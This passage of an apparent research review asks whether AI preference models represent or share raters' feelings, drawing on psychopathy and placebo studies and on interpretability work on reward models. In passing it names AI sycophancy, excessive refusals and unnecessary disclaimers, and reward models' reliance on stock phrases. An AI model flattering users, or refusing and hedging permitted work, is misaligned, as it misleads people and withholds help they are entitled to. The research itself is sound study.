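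But the evidence for emotional empathy came largely from a questionnaire, so it depends on how accurately patients described themselves. A low score might reflect a change in how a patient talks about feelings rather than in the feelings themselves. Injuries also rarely affect only one function, so other losses could have contributed to the patients' answers.

Other studies have found that patients with ventromedial damage are more willing than healthy people to endorse personal harm in dilemmas like the footbridge case. Researchers often attribute this to blunted emotion. If such damage largely spares emotional empathy, their unusual judgements must come from some other emotional loss or from a poorer understanding of other people. Either would be compatible with Prinz's claim that moral judgement depends on emotions other than empathy.

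Autism is not a clear example of the opposite of psychopathy, in which feeling would be intact and understanding impaired. Prinz points out that autistic children with good general abilities seem to learn moral rules, and that the evidence about their empathy is inconsistent.

### Reducing people's own pain

Experimenters can use placebo painkillers to temporarily change what a healthy person feels. Participants receive an inactive treatment that they believe is a painkiller, and some of them feel less pain as a result. The participants then watch another person apparently receive painful electric shocks. If people use their own pain system to share someone else's pain, the placebo should also weaken their response to the other person.

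In 2015, Rütgen and colleagues found that participants whose own pain fell also showed less empathy for another person's pain. Naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, eliminated both effects, which suggests that the body's opioid system helps regulate both pain and empathy for pain.

Later results have been mixed. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, compared 45 people whose pain the placebo had reduced with 45 controls. The placebo group exerted less physical effort to reduce another person's pain and chose to help less often at the lowest level of help. But the two groups did not show the difference in empathy found in the earlier work. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, found no reduction in empathy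 specific to bodily sensation when people saw realistic images of pain.

The placebo design also changes what participants believe. Someone who thinks they have taken a painkiller may expect to react less to any pain, including another person's. To avoid this, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm told participants only that they were taking a contrast agent for a brain scan (*Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, 2026). Each of the 35 participants took naltrexone in one session and an inactive pill in the other, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which.

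The participants then received shocks or watched a person they had met apparently receive them. Participants answered separate questions about their own pain, the other person's pain, and how unpleasant it was to watch. The question about the other person's pain measures whether people can represent a feeling, while the one about unpleasantness is closer to measuring whether they share it.

| Rating of a painful shock | Effect of naltrexone, in standardised units |
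|---|---|
| Participant's own pain | −0.43 |
| Participant's unpleasantness while watching | −0.36 |
| The other person's pain | −0.21 (not significant) |

Braunstein and colleagues expected all three ratings to rise, because naltrexone blocks natural pain relief. Instead, participants' ratings of their own pain and of the unpleasantness they felt while watching fell. The drug had no significant effect on how long they could keep a hand in cold water. It is therefore unclear how naltrexone changed the ratings.

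Naltrexone may have weakened sharing and left representation intact, but it may also have had a small effect on both. Participants' estimates of the other person's pain fell by about half as much as their ratings of their own. That fall was not significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 0.43 or more. When Braunstein and colleagues compared the drug's effects on the two kinds of pain rating directly, the difference was not significant either.

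The task also required very little inference about the other person. A coloured cue indicated whether each shock would be painful, and a photograph then showed a relaxed or pained face. Participants could have estimated the other person's pain from the colour alone, just as a phrase-matching model predicts approval from a stock phrase. A stronger test would vary the other person's pain in ways such cues did not reveal.

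In an exploratory analysis, changes in participants' own pain statistically accounted for the effects on both of the other ratings. This would be expected if people used their own pain system both to estimate and to share others' pain. But a participant who simply gave lower numbers in one session would produce a similar pattern. Braunstein and colleagues also note that the placebo studies all came from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated, although acetaminophen, an ordinary painkiller, has had similar effects.

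### Differences between people and preference models

None of these experiments studied anyone who has never felt anything. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017), in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, describe psychopathy as a combination of largely separate traits that vary continuously across the population. Among their 191 students, those who were more selfish and manipulative tended to show less mature moral reasoning (r = −0.29), but psychopathic traits were not consistently related to accepting harm in dilemmas. Some differences may therefore disappear when researchers combine the traits into one score. *Rational, emotional, or both* reports this pattern in criminal offenders, whose total psychopathy scores had no meaningful association with their moral decisions even though separate components did.

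People with psychopathic traits grew up with some emotions. They may have felt afraid of punishment, angry when someone hurt them or pleased when praised, and learned moral rules partly from those experiences. As adults, they might still apply the rules after the feelings had faded, or without feeling anything at the time. If they made normal moral judgements, that would show that judging does not require much feeling at the time, but not that someone could learn to judge without ever having had feelings.

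A preference model learns from records of other people's choices and reactions. Studies of people cannot show whether a judge could learn from such records alone, because no participant learned that way.

Age may also matter. SPSP's *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals* reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits showed a broader range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with such traits. The adults' reasoning may have matured, or they may have become better at giving socially desirable answers. Retesting the same people as they grew older would not be enough to separate these explanations, since answers would improve with age in either case. Researchers would also need to test participants in situations where they had nothing to gain from making a good impression.

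## Testing models from the outside: altered outputs, unfamiliar data and questionnaires

Unlike a person, a preference model can score the same reply thousands of times, with a single detail changed each time, without its earlier scores influencing later ones. Researchers can also alter a reply so that it contains a cue but would not evoke the feeling raters had when they saw that cue throughout the training data, or the reverse.

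### Changing one detail at a time

A researcher can change a cue while holding the likely feeling constant, for instance by replacing "I'm so sorry for your loss" with an equally kind sentence that is worded differently. If the score falls sharply, the model was relying on the phrase. The researcher can also keep the reply and change the feeling it would cause. Suppose the user explains that she is writing a novel in which a character's mother has died, and asks how the character would clear the flat. The condolences that comforted a bereaved daughter now make no sense, although the word "died" still appears in the prompt. A phrase-matching model would still score them highly, while an inferring model and a sharing model should both score them lower.

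These edits can expose phrase-matching. To tell whether a model infers raters' responses or shares them, a test has to change how a person feels about a reply without changing the reply, using something like the note that a rater dislikes sympathy from software. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a similar test. A language model rates the same content twice, once when the user claims to like it and once when the user claims to dislike it. The "framing gap" is the average difference between the two ratings, so a gap of zero means that the user's opinion has no effect on average. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy in the reward narrowed the gap substantially.

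A gap shows that ratings respond to a person's stated feelings. An inferring model would produce a gap, but so would a model that had only learned to give higher ratings after phrases like "I love this". The test also varies the user's opinion, which may differ from the rater's.

Edits can mislead when they change more than the researcher intended. *RATE* (2024) illustrates this with a feature that should not matter, whether a text starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos to the texts that started with a vowel, and one of these texts scored −7.6. A language model then rewrote it to start with a consonant but also removed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But when the language model rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had no effect.

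*RATE* therefore compares each rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Both have passed through the same language model, so its incidental corrections largely cancel out. Across several preference models and datasets, the corrected estimates differed substantially from the simple ones. They suggested that preference models' well-known bias towards long replies may be mainly an artefact of careless testing. Likewise, rewriting the condolences to remove the stock phrase may also make the reply shorter or stiffer, and the score could fall because of those changes rather than the missing phrase.

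### Which features raise the score

Instead of editing replies, researchers can look for patterns in the scores of existing ones. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two small open preference models from the OpenAssistant project. One had trained on general question-answering and summarisation data. The other had also trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the HH-RLHF replies for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were qualities that the dataset's developers wanted to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were possible distractions. Revel and colleagues then fitted the scores with a regression:

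$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here t(τ) is 1 if text t has feature τ and 0 otherwise, α_i absorbs the effect of prompt i, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β_τ is the feature's "imprint", the number of points the feature adds when the other listed features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model without HH-RLHF and 2.09 in the model with it. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a harmless reply would beat an otherwise identical harmful one 30% of the time in the earlier model and 89% of the time in the later one. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on comparisons evidently moved the score towards what the developers wanted, though eloquence still raised it.

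Like the features that Movva and colleagues found, an imprint is only a correlation. A model that estimated raters' distress and a model that matched alarming words could both have an imprint of 2.09. The labels are another weakness, because Revel and colleagues found that some changed when a different language model assigned them.

In 26% of pairs, the preference model favoured the reply that raters had rejected, even after training on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the raters' choices on 86% of the pairs that both preference models had scored correctly, but on only 34% of the pairs that both had scored wrongly. Some of the raters' choices may have been careless or close to arbitrary, or language models may share a conception of helpfulness and harmlessness that differs from the raters'.

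Revel and colleagues also had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs, changing the tone but preserving the meaning. They kept the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. The preference model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they checked, only sentiment had a significant effect. The odds that the preference model would stop favoring the raters' choice rose by 13% if the chosen reply became less positive and by 12% if the rejected reply became more positive.

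These effects are small and may not be errors. The raters had judged the original wording, and some might have changed their minds about a reply they liked if its wording had been colder. A cue-editing test is more informative when people also judge the edited replies.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often people and four preference models favoured replies that had been altered to add features such as jargon, vagueness or a list structure. The models' preference for structured replies was closest to people's, with a discrepancy of about 15%. They favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did. Language models prompted to act as judges also exaggerated people's preferences, especially for vagueness and sycophancy.

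The excess shows that the models used cues even where those cues no longer predicted approval. It is weaker evidence about feelings, because the vagueness test used questions about language-processing research, which may stir very little feeling in a reader. The same experiment with replies to people in distress would be more relevant.

A model trained on comparisons can fail to learn even simple regularities in raters' choices. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on HH-RLHF. Using the text alone, all ten scored below 0.74 at predicting raters' choices, where guessing scores 0.5. When Oprea and Bâra added four measurements, the best model reached 0.84: the reply's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was in meaning to the prompt. A program can calculate all four from the text, so the original models had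 this information but had not made full use of it.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers who test preference models by editing replies have to guess which cues matter. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this by testing every possible answer of a single token, which is a word or part of one. They had ten open preference models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others. The training data probably contain few replies this short, so the test also shows how the models generalize to unfamiliar data.

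Two models from the same developer scored words very differently. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The other scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. The underlying language model helped explain such differences even after Christian and colleagues accounted for the models' ranking on a standard benchmark.

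Pleasant words generally scored higher than unpleasant ones. The models might favour pleasant words whatever the question, or they might favour words that answer it. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead, unpleasant words tended to score higher, so a fixed preference for pleasant words cannot explain the scores. The scores depended at least partly on whether a word answered the question, which a model can judge without any reaction to the thing the word names.

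However, the scores for "best" and "worst" were not opposites, since many tokens scored badly as answers to both, and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both. In a search for longer answers, the highest score one model gave to a three-token answer was 4.6 for the worst thing and 8.3 for the best thing. Training on comparisons between answers to the same prompt does not determine how scores for different prompts should compare, so this gap does not show that the model penalized gloomy answers.

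Common words also scored higher than rare ones. When Christian and colleagues adjusted for how pleasant the words were, the effect remained significant in eight of the ten models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best". They compare it to people's tendency to like things they have seen often, but suggest it may be left over from the language models' original training to predict text. A model's response can therefore resemble a human bias but have a different cause.

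Christian and colleagues took an independent measure of human preferences from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose which of two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons of more than 7,000 items. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29 between a model and the volunteers, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model ordered about 65% of pairs the same way as the volunteers, and two models ordered about 78% the same way. The models therefore shared tendencies that the volunteers lacked.

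| Item | Volunteers' rank | Average rank across models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Black people | 202.5 | 6,591 |

Five of the models put "Unconditional love" first, and a sixth chose "Compassion". Choosing a word for a feeling does not show that a model has learned what people feel. People also feel strongly about things they don't describe in emotional terms, such as being able to breathe. Christian and colleagues suggest that the models may miss such things because they learn about value from language, without any bodily experience. The comparison is limited because the volunteers also saw pictures, were not a representative sample and answered a different question. "Breathing" is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, even if people value it highly.

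The low rank of "Black people" probably has a different cause. Christian and colleagues think that names of social groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected replies, so the models learn to give the names themselves low scores. Their search for longer answers supports this, because "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A negative evaluation of the group should have lowered the word's score on the "greatest" question and raised it on the "worst" question. Low scores on both are what we would expect if the model had learned to avoid the word. The result is harmful either way, but a low score can look like aversion to a group when it is closer to phrase-matching.

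### Replies from an unfamiliar source

Researchers can also test models on unedited replies from a new source. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with models that judge empathy, which they had trained for a companion chatbot. They suspected that human annotators would favour replies they personally liked over replies that suited the user. So they had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer the user's personality and needs from the conversation, then write replies graded from 1 to 5 from that user's point of view. The conversation's original annotator checked the results. Each training pair contained a polished top-grade reply and a weaker one.

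The judges, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, reason in writing about the user before choosing a reply. They are therefore inferring models by design, though the written reasoning may not determine the verdict. Zhang and colleagues tested them on conversations and labels from the annotators who had supplied the training data, and on candidate replies from a different language model, Kimi-K2. A judge had to pick the right reply in both orders of presentation to get credit, so random guessing would score 25%.

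| Judge | Own annotators' data | Replies from Kimi-K2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 77.7% | 56.6% | −21.1 |
| Empathy judge, 32B | 93.3% | 69.0% | −24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 76.5% | 50.6% | −26.0 |
| Empathy judge, 8B | 83.2% | 53.5% | −29.7 |

The 32B judge scored 93.3% on the familiar data and 69.0% on the unfamiliar data. Most of this drop reflects the difficulty that Qwen3 models have with the Kimi-K2 replies, since Qwen3-32B fell almost as far before it had any empathy training. Training added 15.7 points on the familiar data and 12.4 on the unfamiliar data, so about four-fifths of the improvement carried over. Only about 3 points of the drop appeared with training, and only that part could come from learning the annotators' habits instead of empathy. The 8B judge kept less of its improvement, 2.9 points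 out of 6.6.

Gemini did slightly better on the new replies, so they were not harder for every judge. Something about them must have suited Gemini or hindered Qwen3, but the drop alone does not show what it was. The judges may have lost a stylistic cue, misread the users or both. A drop is also not evidence against sharing raters' responses in particular, because a person who responds with real feeling to familiar expressions of sympathy might also misjudge unfamiliar ones.

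Gemini's steadiness is no evidence that it shares raters' responses either. The steadiness depended on a prompt thousands of tokens long, which the researchers had designed with psychologists, and Gemini's performance collapsed when they shortened the prompt. The collapse is easier to explain if Gemini was following detailed instructions for working out what users want than if it was relying on a response of its own.

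Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a conventional preference model, WorldPM. It scored 98.0% and 78.3% on the two sets, better than their 32B judge on both, although it scores replies separately and so was not tested on answering in both orders. When they used WorldPM to train a chatbot, the replies quickly grew to the maximum permitted length, whatever their quality. WorldPM had overfitted to length because the preferred replies in its training data were usually longer. The length bias that *RATE* suggests is mostly an artefact was therefore real in this case, and a test on unfamiliar replies had not revealed it. The replies from Kimi-K2 may have preserved the link between length and quality, in which case a model that relied on length would still have scored well.

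### Kindness, information and appearances

All these tests ask which output gets the higher score. A more ambitious approach is to infer what a model is trading off when it decides what to say. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, did this with a psychological model of polite speech by Yoon and colleagues. Suppose a friend has baked a terrible cake and asks how it tasted. An honest answer would hurt, a flattering one would mislead, and the speaker may also care about seeming both honest and kind. The model gives each of these concerns a separate weight:

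$$P(u \mid s) \propto e^{\alpha U(u;s)}$$

$$U(u;s) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u;s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

Here s is the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and u is a possible remark. The remaining terms are as follows:

- Informational utility, U_inf, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will assign to the true opinion after hearing the remark.
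- Social utility, U_soc, is the number of stars that the listener will on average believe the speaker gave. It stands in for how good the remark makes the listener feel.
- Presentational utility, U_pre, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will think the speaker has a particular balance of honesty and kindness. That balance, φ, runs from 0 for wholly kind to 1 for wholly informative.
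- The weights ω say how much each concern matters, and α says how reliably the speaker picks the remark with the highest total.

In a hypothetical example, a speaker who doesn't care how they come across can call a one-star cake either "terrible" or "not amazing". "Terrible" would leave the listener 80% sure of one star and expecting 1.2 stars on average, while "not amazing" would leave them 30% sure of one star and expecting 2.5. With weights of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on the listener's feelings, "terrible" has a utility of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.06, and "not amazing" has a utility of −0.46. If α is 3, the speaker says "not amazing" 17% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the utilities become 0.63 and 1.02, and the speaker says it 76% of the time. Murthy and colleagues work in the opposite direction, using how often each remark occurs to find the weights that best explain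 it.

The distinction between social and presentational utility resembles Byrnes's distinction between wanting a friend to be happy and wanting the friend's approval. People show signs of both motives. In the original experiment, those who tried to be both kind and informative tended to describe bad work indirectly, as "not amazing". People who tried only to be informative had the highest presentational weight, 0.62, compared with 0.44 for those who tried only to be kind.

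To see how training changes the weights, Murthy and colleagues trained two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. They used either reinforcement learning with a preference model or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the pairs without a separate preference model. They estimated the weights at regular intervals during training for each of the eight combinations of model, dataset and method.

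The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. Training on HH-RLHF led the models to put more weight on the listener's feelings, while UltraFeedback led them to put more on information. With either dataset, Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. Reinforcement learning brought φ to about 0.7 in all four combinations of model and dataset. With DPO, Qwen's φ rose almost to 1, so its remarks fitted a speaker who wanted to appear wholly informative. The methods may look more similar than they are, because each model trained on the preferences only once and the preference model used for reinforcement learning had trained on parts of both datasets.

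Murthy and colleagues also tested commercial models from 2024 and 2025. Versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than versions that did not, but allowing more reasoning made no further difference.

The weights summarise a language model's outputs, and several kinds of model could produce the same weights. A policy would have a high social weight if the listener's disappointment counted against a remark in its own evaluation. It would also have one if it had learned that raters choose gentle wording, or if it was imitating polite people in its training text. The task wording adds to the ambiguity because it came in three versions. One had the language model predict what someone else would say about the cake, which tests its knowledge of polite speakers. Another put it in the speaker's position, and the third had it act as an assistant. The reported weights average all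 three, so they combine predictions about other people with the language model's own choices. Comparing the versions would be more informative, because a model that could predict how kind speakers behave but did not share their concern might have a high social weight only when predicting someone else.

The method also assumes, in calculating social utility, that each extra star improves the listener's feelings by the same amount. Nobody measured how the remarks made listeners feel. With this many parameters, different sets of weights can fit the same remarks almost equally well, and Murthy and colleagues warn that the estimates may not be robust.

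### Asking models how they feel

Questionnaires are the weakest of these methods because training shapes what a model writes about itself, just as it shapes everything else it writes. Researchers also cannot give them to an ordinary preference model, which only scores text.

The contrast in *Heartificial Intelligence* between understanding emotions and sharing them depends on such a questionnaire. On a test of which emotion a situation would cause, GPT-4o scored 0.80, compared with 0.71 for psychology students. On the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks how often people share or respond to others' feelings, it scored 14, while students averaged about 44.6. The emotion test has correct answers, which a model can work out, but the empathy questionnaire asked the models to answer as if describing their own emotional experiences. A chatbot that has learned to deny having feelings will score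 low on it regardless of its internal states. The results therefore resemble the psychopathic pattern of intact understanding and missing feeling, but they don't show that the model has it.

The scores are also suspicious because five of the 11 models scored exactly 0. The questionnaire has 16 items worth up to 4 points each, and standard scoring reverses the eight that describe a lack of empathy, so a model that answered "never" to everything should score 32. To score 0, a model would have to reject every empathetic statement and fully endorse every callous one. More likely, the models refused to answer or the scoring omitted the reversal, and either problem could also have lowered GPT-4o's score.

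Even a questionnaire designed for language models predicted their behaviour poorly. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviours, such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The 25 models gave consistent answers over 30 repetitions. Contreras also had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and these ratings was 0.09, and the data were consistent with no correlation. Models were somewhat better at reporting how wordy they were, with a correlation of 0.40. If self-reports are this poor a guide to refusals and disclaimers, which anyone can observe, there is little reason to trust them about internal states.

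Consistent answers were not necessarily accurate, and checking them against other AI systems can hide inaccuracies. Self-reports of responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with language-model judges' verdicts, but only 0.18 with people's ratings.

A self-report would be more useful if it helped to explain a model's choices, because a shared response must by definition drive scores or choices. Marks and Vollberg (2026) looked for such a link in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked language models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50, and to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money.

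When each outcome appeared in a separate prompt, most of the models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale, but large losses only halfway to the bottom. People in the same task rate the two about equally. A language model without preference training showed the same asymmetry. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may learn it from ordinary writing, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. If so, the ratings would reflect how people write about feelings more than how they feel.

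The ratings also depended on how the researchers presented the outcomes. For GPT-5 nano, ten times as much money increased the reported feeling by about half when the outcomes appeared separately, but more than ninefold when they all appeared in one list. An evaluative state that governed the model's choices would have to be more stable than these ratings, so if the model has such a state, the ratings measure it poorly.

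The preference for gains over losses largely disappeared in the models' choices. Marks and Vollberg tried to predict each model's choices from its own ratings, but these predictions were not reliably better than predictions based on money alone. The ratings helped in one case, when Kimi K2.5 could see its earlier ratings while choosing, but only compared with a formula that assumed every simulated participant had the same attitude to money. The advantage disappeared when the formula allowed participants to differ.

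Even this difference between reported feelings and choices could have come from the same underlying values. A choice always compares one outcome with another, and the asymmetry in the ratings also tended to weaken when the models could compare outcomes. Marks and Vollberg propose asking models to rate a user's feelings as well as their own. If a prompt described a user who did not care about money, a model that could represent that user should lower its ratings for the user. If its ratings for itself fell equally, they would probably be following the description. If they stayed the same and also predicted its choices, the self-reports would be stronger evidence than they are now.

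## Measurements inside preference models and the language models they are built from

A language model's answers about its own feelings are weak evidence about its internal states, but researchers can measure those states directly. As the model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A property such as sadness often corresponds to a direction in that space, so the activations for sadder text lie further along it. Most of this research concerns chat assistants. Preference models start out as the same kind of language model, so the findings may carry over, but few researchers have checked.

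### Information that is present and information that is used

If a probe can predict from a network's activations whether a reply will comfort the rater, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In a preference model, the score is a weighted sum of the final activations plus a constant, r = w·h + b. Suppose there are only two final activations, one for how comforting the reply is and one for its length, with weights of 0 and 0.5. A probe could predict comfort perfectly from the first activation, but changing that activation would not change the score.

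Researchers have to change a variable to find out whether a network uses it. Steering adds a direction to the activations, and ablation removes one. Steering shows that a variable can affect the output, but a large addition may put the network in a state that no real text would produce. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) steered a language model along an axis from pain to pleasure while it made a decision. Small additions had almost no effect. Large ones changed the margin between two of the options from 1.25 to 2.19 in one steering direction and to −0.31 in the other. Ablation is better evidence that a network relies on a variable when it processes ordinary text.

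A third method, patching, copies activations from one run of the network into another. It can locate a layer that affects the output, but that layer may only pass information along. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) therefore followed patching with steering in three small language models. Adding a "good news" direction to the activations on 50 emotionally neutral prompts raised the average valence score by 1.1 to 4.4 points, and subtracting it made the result more negative for 70% to 84% of the prompts.

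These experiments need controls, because almost any large disturbance changes a network's output. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares emotion directions with 50 random directions of the same length, and compares removing a group of emotion directions with 50 random removals. The random removals are not perfectly matched, because removing directions in which the activations have large components changes the activations more.

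Finding out which parts of a network affect the score requires intervening on them, because their calculated contributions can be misleading. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) split the scores of two preference models into contributions from their components that add up exactly to the score. Nadaf then swapped each component's activations between the preferred and rejected outputs and measured how much the score changed. The components with large contributions were not the ones with large effects, and the average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. One likely reason is that other components compensate when one changes.

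### Features that raise and lower the score

Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to describe differences between replies, can also break a network's activations down into features. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is an early example. It studied a preference model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. The researchers learned 32,000 features at each of six layers, estimated each feature's effect on the score, and then removed the 300 most important features one at a time.

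Many of these features responded to stock phrases. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did telling the user "you're right" and admitting a mistake. Web addresses lowered the score. A commenter found that when only one reply in a training pair contained "https://", raters had rejected that reply in 940 cases and preferred it in 199. A model that penalised every web address would therefore have matched the raters' choice in 83% of those pairs.

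This is direct evidence of phrase-matching. However, the model was small and weak, and the study covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps. The tests used short, artificial conversations, so the model may have relied on subtler properties when it scored ordinary replies. Removing the features did not fully close the score gaps, so something else also contributed to them.

Later work has made the method more practical. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the preference model, so that each score can be traced to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features related to safety. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) suppressed features related to formatting in six preference models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hardest part of a benchmark, where the worse reply is presented more attractively.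 These features were mostly in the early layers, as one would expect, since formatting takes little processing to detect.

These studies show that preference models use superficial cues, which researchers can find and remove. None of them provides evidence that the models represent or share raters' feelings.

### What was there before preference training

Other researchers have looked for the qualities that raters are supposed to reward. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained probes to read six properties of a reply, none of them a feeling, from a preference model's final activations: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

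On the easier version of the harmlessness test, the probe was right 80.4% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, and 86.5% and 90.9% of the time with two preference models from the same family. So most of the information was available before anyone trained the network to score replies. Some of the other tasks are harder to interpret. On complexity, for example, five preference models scored exactly 90.9%, which would make sense if their probes always gave the most common answer.

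Huo and colleagues also measured how close a reply's activations were to the typical activations for each property, and took closeness as a sign that the model relied on that property. But closeness shows only where the activations lie, so, like a probe, it can't establish that the model uses the property.

The underlying language model also affects which answers a preference model scores highly. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, extended the earlier test of one-word answers to 54 questions about the best and worst things. They compared words for agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with words for communion, such as "love" and "friends". For questions about the best things, preference models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed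 for questions about the worst things.

The language models showed the same difference before any preference training. To compare two of them, Christian and colleagues used the fact that any language model can be described as another one that has been rewarded for certain outputs. The implied reward for an output y to a prompt x is

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

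where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the output, β is a scaling factor and c(x) is the same for every output to that prompt. They weighted the comparison so that words neither model would ever produce did not dominate it. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, "Freedom" had a higher implied reward than "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own preference models, built on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but was still there after 77,000 comparisons. In their experiments, roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to reduce the gap substantially, and they still did not close the one between models built on Qwen and the others.

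A preference model's scores can therefore reflect values that it did not learn from its raters. If its ranking matches a rater's feelings, the match may come from the text that the underlying language model was trained on. But these measurements use only scores and word probabilities, not activations. Ranking "love" highly may only reflect how often people praise love in writing, so the result is not evidence that the model represents feelings or shares them.

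### Removing a direction from a preference model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether they could remove unwanted preferences from five preference models. To find the direction for uncertainty, they gave each model pairs of answers that were identical except that one began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the final activations for each kind of answer, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, they removed it from the activations h:

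$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Removing the direction p from the final activations h lowers the score by exactly (p·h)(w·p), because the score is a sum of those activations weighted by w. If the activations extend 3 units along p and w·p is 0.5, the score falls by 1.5. If w·p is 0, removing the direction doesn't change the score, no matter how accurately a probe can read it.

Before the intervention, all five models preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant wrong ones. Removing the direction reduced this bias. The models then tended to favour confident wording on questions where they could identify the right answer and hesitant wording where they could not, a more useful distinction that the cruder preference for confidence had masked. A direction for stock condolences might similarly mask an estimate of whether a reply would comfort anyone.

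This method also worked on biases related to length and answer position, but not on sycophancy. A response to someone's distress depends heavily on context, so it may resemble sycophancy more than length. Directions can also overlap, so removing an "emotion" direction could remove several other things as well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that sycophantic and overlong replies occupy almost the same region of a preference model's activations, and that a detector trained on one kind also detects the other.

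No one appears to have published a study that extracts or removes an emotion direction from a preference model. Nadaf's software can add a concept to a preference model's activations and measure how the score changes, but its built-in concepts are confidence, formality, agreement, verbosity, hedging and helpfulness.

The missing experiment could use the grieving user from earlier. A researcher would combine the two replies with two notes about the rater:

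| | Note: the rater likes sympathy from software | Note: the rater dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Condolences | Rater should like the reply | Rater should dislike it |
| Checklist | Rater should dislike the reply | Rater should like it |

The researcher can average the activations for the two combinations the rater should like, then subtract the average for the other two to get a direction for the rater's expected reaction. Each reply and each note appears once in each average, so their wording cancels out. Subtracting the two checklist cases from the two condolence cases gives a second direction, for the difference between the replies regardless of the rater's reaction. With many such sets of replies, the researcher could remove each direction in turn and compare the effect with that of random removals of a similar size.

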